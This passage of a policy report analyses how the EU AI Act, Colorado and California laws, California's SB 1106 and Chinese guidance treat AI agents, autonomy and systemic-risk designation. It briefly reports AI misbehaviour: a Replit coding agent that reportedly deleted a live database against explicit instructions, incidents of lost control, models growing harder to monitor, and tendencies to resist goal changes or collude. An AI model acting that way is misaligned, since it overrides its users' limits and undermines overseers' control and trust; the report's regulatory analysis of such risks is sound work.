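| (e), second part | Level of autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Agency |
| (f) | Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Number of businesses exposed |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Number of people exposed |

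Criteria (a) to (c) are nearly one criterion, since the number of parameters and training tokens largely determines training compute. A model below 10^25 FLOP can have a lot of parameters or a lot of data, but not both, so these criteria will rarely give strong grounds for designating it.

Data quality is the exception. A distilled model can fall far below the compute threshold, but a regulator who saw that a frontier model had generated its training data would have a reason to test the distilled model.

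Criterion (d) refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, so the Commission can compare an image generator with the best image generators rather than with chatbots. The criterion also mentions biological sequences, but this helps the Commission designate a model such as ESM3 only if the model counts as general-purpose.

Only criterion (f) has a numerical threshold. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. Meeting this criterion does not by itself designate the model as posing systemic risk. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, relies much more heavily on reach. Its systemic-risk duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic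 Risk*).

Counting registered users can also miss some of the most widely used models, because people who download an open-weight model often don't have to register with its developer.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) complains that it isn't clear which circumstances, apart from the number of business users and parameters, would lead the Commission to find high-impact capabilities. Even the parameter criterion is unclear, because the Annex doesn't specify how many parameters would count in favour of designation. In the legal terms introduced at the start of this report, Annex XIII is a standard that backs up a rule, the compute threshold. A provider that stops training just below that threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations, may still have its model designated, and it can't easily predict whether the Commission will do so.

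Hacker and colleagues object to using the criteria to compare a model with the most advanced ones. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when those models cause it. Their framework includes risks that can't be traced to a single model, such as many autonomous agents failing in parallel.

The Commission could answer part of this objection by relying on a model's impact. Recital 111 supports this approach, since it treats significant reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But a recital can't override an article, and Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A designation based on reach alone might therefore fail in court.

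### From an alert to a designation

The Commission can start the designation process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, part of the regulation that governs the panel, requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which is 31 experts when all 60 seats are filled.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then investigate, after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't have to designate the model.

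The only panel alerts that Article 52 mentions as a basis for designation are those about a concrete risk. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission could use information from any other alert to designate a model on its own initiative. The concrete-risk ground also suits agency-related risk. If an agent kept breaking into companies' computers across several countries, the panel could describe what happened without waiting for a benchmark to measure the model's autonomy.

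A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to show that the model does not present systemic risks, but when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII, the Commission has to justify its conclusion that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 doesn't provide for a hearing before the decision, though general EU law should give the provider a chance to comment. The provider could also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

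The passage of time alone could create a new reason. A designated model that stays on the market while its rivals improve may no longer be equivalent to the most advanced models, even though it is no less able to do harm than before.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII by early December 2026. The Act requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel, updated in November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert.

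The Commission may have had little need so far to designate models on grounds other than compute, because the models that worry regulators most are probably well above 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

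A higher threshold would make designation more important. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 50 models will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover these models, and the Commission would probably have to designate any that it still considered dangerous.

### A model's autonomy and a system's permissions

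The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, though the Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary. Autonomy could be decisive when the other criteria are evenly balanced, but that doesn't mean it would be enough by itself. Nor can it lead to a designation if the agent's model isn't general-purpose.

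Annex XIII refers to the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to", but it isn't obvious which tools count, because a model has access to tools only when somebody builds it into a system. A company might offer the same model through a chat app with no tools and through an interface that lets customers connect anything they like, including a payment account.

The Commission could assess a model's autonomy by testing how well it can use tools and carry out long tasks when given the opportunity. This would be more workable than looking only at the provider's own products or counting every tool that customers connect. The provider's own products would be easy to check, but a provider could make its model appear less autonomous by leaving the riskier products to other companies. Counting customers' tools would come closer to the actual risk, but the count would change from day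 to day and the provider might not know it.

Such a test would measure how well a model works alone, which is only part of agency. It could justify designating a distilled model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but could finish tasks that take a person a working week. It would help little with a much weaker model that had permission to delete a hospital's records, because the Commission would struggle to show that the model's capabilities were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

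### Five questions about autonomy

To use this criterion, the Commission also needs a way to measure autonomy. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks could provide one. They searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies used. They selected five common ones and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts.

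The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. Almost 60% came from MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and another 30% came from BBQ, which tests for social bias. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions according to the capabilities and behavioural tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A question could have several labels.

Prandi and colleagues next gave the sample to three language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole set. The table gives its counts for the capabilities most relevant to agency.

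| Capability | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Control of physical systems | 277 |
| Use of tools, including computers | 191 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Four of the five autonomy questions came from MMLU, and the other came from a test of common sense. Even these five could easily be mislabelled, because experts judged about 22% of Gemini's capability labels in the sample to be wrong, and the full set is large. It's also hard to see how an exam question could show whether a model can work unsupervised for an afternoon.

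The choice of benchmarks made a low count likely. Prandi and colleagues excluded tests of coding and mathematics because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety. Their final set therefore lacks SWE-bench, although they found in their review that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults in real software, which is much closer to an agent's work than an exam is.

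Counting questions also understates the value of agent tests, because one day-long task can reveal more about autonomy than thousands of short questions. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's time horizons, for example, used only 228 tasks. *Bench-2-CoP* is good evidence that a regulator can't judge autonomy from the usual exam scores, but much weaker evidence that nobody was measuring autonomy in 2025.

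### Newer evaluations

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) organise the tests in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* around the Code's four main systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. They gave each model reworded versions of an item and a simulated workplace scenario, with invented documents and conversation history and some pressure to finish a task.

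Scoring each item by the model's worst response instead of its average lowered total scores by 14 to 37 points. Average scores can therefore hide failures that matter for an agent, which may act on its worst decision before anyone sees it.

Loss of control gets its own score, on a scale where higher is safer. Anthropic's models scored 75.4 and Mistral's 25.2. These scores describe how the models tend to behave, with no adjustment for how capable they are. Users of the dashboard can add capability with this formula:

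score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a general measure of capability, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. If s is 80 and c is 60, the result is 80 when w is 0, about 57 when w is 0.5, and 40 when w is 1. But c comes from a general intelligence index, so it doesn't isolate how well a model works alone. Emmerson and colleagues also cite EU-Agent-Bench (2025), which tests whether agents respect EU legal norms, so it too mostly measures behaviour.

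METR's time horizon, which now covers longer tasks, comes closer to the measure the Commission needs to apply Annex XIII. The Commission could use it to compare a smaller model with the most advanced ones, but would still have to decide which scaffold and how much inference compute to use.

The AI Office is expanding its ability to test models. The European Commission says the office's recent call for technical assistance includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser on subjects including model evaluation, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

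If the AI Office found a measure it trusted, the Commission could add it to the test without a full amendment to the Act. Articles 51 and 52 let the Commission add benchmarks and specify the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It could, for example, specify that a time horizon above a certain length counts strongly towards designation. Providers could then better judge whether a model was likely to be designated, but they could also try to keep its time horizon below the threshold.

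### Autonomy in the duties that follow

Autonomy matters more after a model enters the systemic-risk tier, when its provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider can use the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice to show that it complies. The Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

Under the Code, providers look for sources of risk in a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. The capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long periods and using tools. Propensities are behavioural tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other models. Affordances depend on the setting in which people use the model, including the tools it can access and the amount of human oversight. The Code therefore has a separate category for facts about the system around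 the model, whereas Annex XIII covers them only as features of the model.

Suppose the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP turns its chatbot into an agent that works overnight on customers' servers. The training compute stays the same, but the provider's risk assessment should change because the model now has more tools and less supervision. The provider may need to run new tests with a realistic scaffold and add safeguards, such as limits on which files the agent can delete. A provider that made the same change to an undesignated model below the threshold would have none of these duties.

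The Commission has started to ask how providers of systemic-risk models are meeting their safety duties. The AI Office's August information requests included additional questions for these providers about those duties, according to Mätzler. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It could ask all this without first deciding how autonomous the models were.

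Much still depends on what providers tell the Commission. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify both compute use and evaluation results. Evaluation results on autonomy may be harder to check than compute use, because a provider that tests its model with a poor scaffold can honestly report that the model works badly on its own.

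## High-risk use lists and laws triggered by decisions about people

The EU's high-risk category and the rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California depend on what people use a system for, whereas the EU's systemic-risk tier depends mostly on what a model can do. Use-based rules can therefore impose heavy duties for a small, cheap program that ranks job applicants and almost none for a much more capable agent that manages someone's inbox.

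### The EU's two routes

Article 6 of the AI Act gives two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body.

The second route covers uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Annex names particular uses within each area and that the list is exhaustive, so a system used in one of these areas isn't high-risk under this route unless its use is listed. In employment, for instance, the list includes choosing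 whom to hire but, according to the Commission's examples, not planning business trips or allocating desks.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

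Most systems on the market before the cut-off date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. This may help makers of fixed scoring tools more than makers of agents, who might replace the model or add tools every few months.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety. A component is therefore not high-risk merely because it runs without a person.

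### Intended purpose and the exemptions

Both routes depend on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so a hiring tool is high-risk even if nobody has used it yet.

The European Commission says human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list. A program that only suggests a shortlist counts as a hiring tool, and so does one that sends the rejection letters itself. Autonomy matters later, when the provider has to comply, because the Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

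Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or confirming that an applicant is a member of the bar
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished report
- finds patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them, such as signs of bias in old hiring records
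- prepares material for an assessment, such as by translating documents

The first exemption, for narrow procedural tasks, is hard to tell apart from the last, for preparatory tasks. On its *Employment* page, the European Commission calls filing CVs in a searchable database a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. One of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool that gives each applicant a risk score. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment simplified this registration but still requires it.

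The exemptions remove false positives based on how much a system affects a decision about a person, regardless of what else the system can do. An interview scheduler qualifies for an exemption even if it has permission to edit every calendar in the company.

### One agent, two jobs

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two agents built the same way, from a language model that can call on other software. The agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while the one that summarises meetings is subject only to the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act, which include telling people they are dealing with AI and marking generated content.

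A software company could sell both, with the same model and the same access to files, email and calendars. The meeting agent reads a transcript, writes a summary and emails each person a to-do list. None of these tasks is on the Annex III list, so the agent doesn't need an exemption.

The hiring agent reads 300 CVs and ranks the ten best. Selecting job applicants is a listed use. The ranking largely determines who gets an interview, so the task is neither narrowly procedural nor merely preparatory, and scoring each applicant's suitability is likely to count as profiling anyway. A recruiter's power to override the ranking doesn't change this. From December 2027, the company has to meet all the high-risk duties for this agent, even though it has the same model and permissions as the other agent.

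The company might try to avoid this by splitting the work between separate agents that extract qualifications, compare them with the job description and sort the results. The European Commission would treat these agents as a single system if their combined output influences the decision, and its draft explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. A scheduler that is genuinely separate and has no influence on the selection keeps its exemption.

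The meeting agent can also come closer to the high-risk category if the meeting is a job interview. A neutral summary might count as preparatory work, but a summary that grades the applicant's answers would closely resemble a scoring system the Commission lists as high-risk.

This classification makes sense for protecting applicants from unfair treatment, but it is a poor guide to the risk of an agent acting on its own. The company could limit the hiring agent to reading CVs and producing a list, while letting the meeting agent send messages and delete old files without approval. If the meeting agent misread an invitation and sent confidential minutes to a competitor, its own action would cause the harm, but it would still be in the lightly regulated group.

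### Colorado's two laws and California's rules

Colorado's first law on the subject, SB 24-205 of 2024, also regulated "high-risk" AI systems and required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge was pending.

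On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the high-risk category and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the trigger has four elements:

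1. **Technology.** It processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
2. **Person.** The decision is about a consumer, which includes employees and job applicants.
3. **Field.** The decision affects access to education, employment, a home, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or the terms on which the person gets them.
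4. **Influence.** The output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options.

Companies must give notice when they use such technology. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the part the technology played in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Developers must tell their customers about the technology's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data.

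The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted California's rules in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law. They cover a similar set of decisions but apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

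| | EU, Annex III | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the technology be AI? | Yes | No | No |
| Required link to a decision | A listed intended purpose; many listed uses involve judging people | Output materially influences the decision | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |
| Does human review remove the duties? | No, though it may help to show that an exemption applies | No, if the output still affects the outcome | Yes, if the review is genuine |
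| Main duties | Risk management, data checks, logging, human oversight | Notice, explanation, correction, human reconsideration | Risk assessment, notice, access to information, opt-out with exceptions |
| Duties start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for the decision rules |

California's rules come closest to an autonomy trigger, since they can stop applying when a person takes a real part in the decision. But they measure only whether a person makes one particular decision, not how many steps the system takes on its own or what it can change along the way.

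### A formula that counts and an agent that doesn't

A very simple program can meet these tests. Take a Colorado landlord whose website scores applicants for a flat like this:

score = 20 + 3 × (years in current job) − 10 × (late rent payments in the past two years)

The website rejects anyone who scores below 25. An applicant with four years in the same job and one late payment scores 20 + 12 − 10 = 22, and doesn't get the flat.

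The formula has no training compute, generality or goals, but it meets all four elements of Colorado's test. The law excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning, but no human analysis is involved here. California's rules would also apply if the landlord's business is large enough to fall under the state's privacy law. The EU Act probably would not apply, because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the landlord chose these weights by hand. Renting a home isn't on the Act's Annex III list either, though a tenant score might count as a credit score, which is on the list.

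If the aim is to prevent unfair treatment, the law is right to cover a simple scoring formula. A rejected applicant loses the flat whether the score came from three numbers or from a language model. A crude formula may even be worse, since it can't account for a late payment that was the bank's fault.

These laws are harder to apply to agents that act without making decisions about people. The next table draws on a survey of common agents by Nannini and colleagues.

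| Agent | What it can do | High-risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Rank applicants, schedule interviews, draft rejections | Yes |
| Accounting | Check invoices and trigger payments | Only if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Issue refunds and change orders | Only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Personal assistant | Manage email and book travel | No |
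| IT operations | Restart services and install updates | Only in critical infrastructure |

An accounting agent that pays a forged invoice for €200,000 makes no decision about a person's access to work, credit or housing. When such an agent does assess the other party, that party is often a company, and the European Commission says that a system which scores only the creditworthiness of companies is outside the high-risk list.

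The duties can miss systems that need them, such as personal assistants. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft EU standard on AI cybersecurity illustrates limits on permissions with an email agent that only needs to read messages, and so shouldn't be able to send or delete them. But the standard supports the duties for high-risk systems, so the provider of an ordinary email assistant doesn't have to follow it.

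The IT agent is an exception because the EU list covers some systems that never assess a person. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Here, as in the product route, the list tracks physical danger. An agent that controls the pressure in a gas network could be high-risk because of what it does, but one that restarts the gas company's billing servers probably isn't, especially under the narrower definition of a safety component.

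Colorado's definition of a "consequential decision" also includes an action about a consumer that relates to one of the listed fields, so an agent that closes somebody's benefits claim could be covered even if nobody calls that a decision. But the definition would be hard to apply to an agent that accidentally deletes a thousand claim files while freeing up disk space. The claimants might all lose their payments for a month, but the agent would have made no determination about any of them. The law also excludes activities related to cybersecurity, system reliability and fraud prevention, all of which are suitable work for agents.

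### Agents with no fixed purpose

Many companies sell general-purpose agents, so the provider may not know whether a customer will use one to plan a holiday or to choose which employees to dismiss. Nannini and colleagues say that such providers can either exclude high-risk uses, both in their contracts and by technical means, or design the agent to meet the strictest requirements they can foresee.

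Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system sold as broadly applicable is high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising shows the system picking job candidates.

If the exclusion is valid, the duties can move to the customer. An employer that turns a general agent into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but the 2026 amendment exempts it if it clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. A small employer could then be responsible for testing an agent that it didn't build and can't inspect, although the rules for general-purpose models would still entitle some companies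 that build on a model to information about it.

Colorado has a similar exclusion for chatbots and other tools that give consumers information or generate content. It applies only if an acceptable-use policy prohibits using the content in consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends the tool for such decisions. A landlord who sets up a chatbot to choose tenants would probably lose the exclusion, even if the policy prohibits that use.

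Exclusions are less useful when the agent picks the method. A warehouse manager might tell a general agent to cut overtime costs, expecting it to find a better delivery schedule. The agent might instead score workers on punctuality and give the best shifts to those with the highest scores. The Commission gives this way of allocating shifts as an example of a high-risk use, but neither the provider nor the manager intended it.

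The EU test fits this case badly because the provider sets the intended purpose before the sale, while the agent chooses its plan afterwards. A regulator could argue that the use was foreseeable and that the provider should have excluded it. Colorado's test fits better because it depends on whether the output influenced a decision about the workers' employment. But the employer must give notice before the decision, and it can't if it doesn't know what the agent is about to do.

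### Harm in use and the limits of a list

The main argument for regulating uses is that a model affects people only when somebody uses it, for example to decide whom to hire. The same language model may be harmless in one office and ruin someone's career in another, but a rule about the model would have to treat both offices alike. Nannini and colleagues add that EU legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of an AI system so that they wouldn't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed.

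Use lists also avoid some of the problems with compute thresholds. Better algorithms and distillation can make a threshold out of date, but being turned down for a job will matter just as much to the applicant in ten years. A company can check whether its product is on the list without estimating anyone's training compute. A list also covers systems that work badly, which is important because an inaccurate hiring tool may do more harm than an accurate one.

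The rules have been less predictable than this suggests. The EU postponed its start dates by 12 to 16 months shortly before the first one, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. By early December 2026, the main duties in the EU, Colorado and California had yet to start, so there was no enforcement record for judging how well any of the three tests worked.

The larger problem for agency-related risk is that these lists mostly describe decisions about people, while an agent can do harm through many other actions. Other EU laws apply to some of these actions, as Nannini and colleagues note. For example, data protection law covers most agents that handle personal data, and payment law may cover those connected to a payment service. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start with an inventory of everything the agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the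 people it can affect. This is sensible, but the AI Act doesn't use such an inventory to decide which agents are high-risk.

The Commission reviews the EU's list every year and can add uses without a full amendment to the Act. Autonomy can influence these additions, because the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. But a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could add another kind of employment tool, for example, but not a separate category for agents with permission to delete a company's files or spend its money. That would require a new area, which only Parliament and the Council can create.

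## Laws and bills that name agents or autonomy

The first definition in the EU's AI Act mentions autonomy. It covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose definition of AI many lawmakers have borrowed. The Act's definition includes agents along with almost everything else people call AI. A few recent bills and a Chinese policy document are instead meant to single out agents, or what agents can do.

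### A scale with no minimum

Under the OECD's definition, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". This describes AI systems as a group but doesn't help an official decide which ones need additional rules, just as knowing that vehicles vary in weight doesn't show which drivers need a further licence.

EU legislators and California both moved the remark about varying autonomy into the definition of a single system. California defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Taken literally, this would require each system to change its level of autonomy, though nobody seems to read it that way. California's definition took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes by July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026).

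According to a recital to the EU Act, AI systems have some degree of independence from human involvement. A driverless taxi has enough independence to qualify, and so does a spam filter, because nobody approves each message it moves. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find similar wording in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which allows for arrangements "from fully autonomous to fully manual". In Heim and Koessler's terms, these definitions specify a metric but no value for it.

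The EU definition requires inference, which excludes some software, probably including the landlord's formula from the previous section. But that formula rejects tenants without any human involvement, so it is more autonomous than many programs the definition covers.

No later test in the EU Act sets a minimum level of autonomy either, though such a test could make the Act's broad definition harmless. Autonomy is one factor when the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII. It also affects how much human oversight a high-risk system needs, but only after the system's use has made it high-risk.

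### Whether autonomy is a scale at all

Osmond and Jego think the wording is mistaken as well as vague. They compared eleven definitions with technical documentation from six AI developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They concluded that regulators treat autonomy as a matter of degree when it comes from a change in how the software is built. An ordinary chatbot produces an answer and stops. To make an agent, a programmer puts the model in a loop:

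1. The model writes text that includes a request to use a tool.
2. A surrounding program recognises the request and carries it out, for example by changing a database.
3. The program adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit.

Osmond and Jego see a difference in kind between a chatbot and an agent because a system either has such a loop or doesn't.

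Osmond and Jego also find that official definitions confuse a model's capability with a system's design. The G7 aimed its AI principles at "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". Osmond and Jego argue that a state-of-the-art model used only to write text has no agency, while an older, smaller model has a great deal if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. They are right, and compute thresholds and the EU's general-purpose category have the same weakness.

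The argument against a scale is less convincing. Even if a system either has a loop or doesn't, its owner can require approval for every action, only for payments, or for nothing. Feng and colleagues got five levels of autonomy from one agent by changing only the user's role. Osmond and Jego rely on degrees themselves, since their definition of an agentic system requires "minimal human intervention" and they warn that regulators who start at Level 4 or 5 will leave out risky agents at Level 3. A law could sensibly depend on both whether a system has a loop with tools and how much it can do before a person has to approve.

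Osmond and Jego also overstate developers' control over an agent when they write that its permissions, its code and its developer's instructions strictly bound its behaviour. Permissions do limit an agent if the software enforces them, but written instructions don't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2025 case in which a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

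The same assumption weakens their proposed definition, which describes an agentic system as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". The law is most needed when an agent ignores its guardrails, but a company could then argue that its agent no longer meets the definition.

Osmond and Jego also object to guidance from the government of New South Wales that describes agents as continuously learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, and what looks like learning is usually stored text that the software feeds back to the model. Osmond and Jego worry that regulators will demand a new assessment when "the system has not changed at all", but this treats a fixed model as a fixed system, a mistake they criticise in others. The stored text is part of the system, so an agent with a month of saved notes may act differently from a new one.

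Under the EU Act, a company that builds a system on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is normally the provider of that system. It is therefore too harsh, in this one respect, to describe the "provider" as the maker of the underlying model and say the Act gives no clear answer when another company puts that model in a loop and connects it to a live database.

The survey's eleven sources include a bank's press release, an academic working paper and a 2020 framework from Singapore that predates today's agents. Of these sources, only the EU Act is binding legislation. The survey is therefore better evidence of the vocabulary officials and companies use than of how the law treats agents.

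### California's attempt to define agentic AI

California's SB 1106, introduced by state senator Christopher Cabaldon in February 2026, came close to what Osmond and Jego want because it defined agentic AI by what a system can do with tools. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, said the bill would have been the first US law, federal or state, to define the term.

The June version covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose outputs involve chance. A system also had to be capable of all of the following:

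- working towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them
- carrying out actions, such as running code, using outside tools, making purchases or logging in to accounts
- getting outside its own network or command environment, or the user's

The Center for AI and Digital Policy had three objections. First, "stochastic" describes today's language models but not every agent, and an enforcement agency would have had to prove how much chance affects a system. (A developer can also make a language model far more predictable by having it always choose the most likely next word.) Second, requiring all three abilities would have excluded an agent that spends money and runs code but never leaves its network. Third, the group expected specific items such as purchases to go out of date.

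The committee agreed that the definition was too narrow and too complicated. In its analysis, the committee argues that a lasting definition should describe what a system does, not how it does it, because developers keep changing their methods. Osmond and Jego prefer to define agents by their mechanism, which is easier for an engineer to inspect. Their approach risks becoming outdated, as the word "stochastic" illustrates, though a loop with tools is a more lasting feature than randomness in the output.

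The July amendment dropped "stochastic" and made leaving the network one example of acting in the world. An agentic system now had to pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing them into tasks or delegating them, adjust its behaviour to results without waiting for the user, and be able to act in the world. The definition excluded a system that only responds to direct prompts and cannot reach other computers or run commands on its own. The list of actions ends with "operating outside its own", with the noun missing.

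This definition has no test of skill, so a weak agent with access to a payment account would count. A robot vacuum cleaner might too, since it divides a floor into sections and changes its route when a chair is in the way. Feng and colleagues' harmless agent whose only tool is a calculator might also count, because using an external tool counts as acting in the world. AlphaGo probably wouldn't, since its moves affect only a game.

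The Center for AI and Digital Policy's own proposal was narrower because it required "multiple coordinated AI agents". A single agent that emptied a bank account would not have counted as agentic AI. Similarly, a February 2026 OECD paper quoted by the committee uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" generally for several that work together. Osmond and Jego find the same requirement in documents from the European Commission and the EU's data protection supervisor. Their criticism of it is persuasive, because the damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach, however many models are involved.

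Meeting the California definition would have had very few consequences. The state's Office of Emergency Services would have had to consider agents when recommending how to protect critical infrastructure, and the Department of Technology would have had to list the agents that state agencies use or plan to use. Agencies would in effect have classified their own software. Developers would have had no new duties, and a private company could have run the Replit agent as before.

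The duties are so light that a definition covering vacuum cleaners causes only some extra paperwork. But the committee wanted an umbrella term that later statutes could borrow, as statutes had borrowed the definition of AI. A later law that made companies liable for their agents' actions would have needed to narrow the definition.

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0, and the committee's analysis recorded no opposition. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, records that the committee held the bill on 13 August, which normally ends a bill's chances for the session. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2026) lists 293 measures for the same decision that day, so the result may have had little to do with how the bill defined an agent.

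### Authority to act for somebody

California's definition depends on what a system is able to do. A law can also start from what somebody has authorised it to do.

China's Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents, dated 8 May 2026, sort decisions into three kinds: those the user keeps, those the agent may make only with the user's authorisation, and those left to the agent. If a family uses an agent to plan a holiday, for example, a parent might decide whether a child may travel alone, while the agent might need permission to pay for the tickets but compare fares by itself. A single autonomy score for the whole system would hide these differences.

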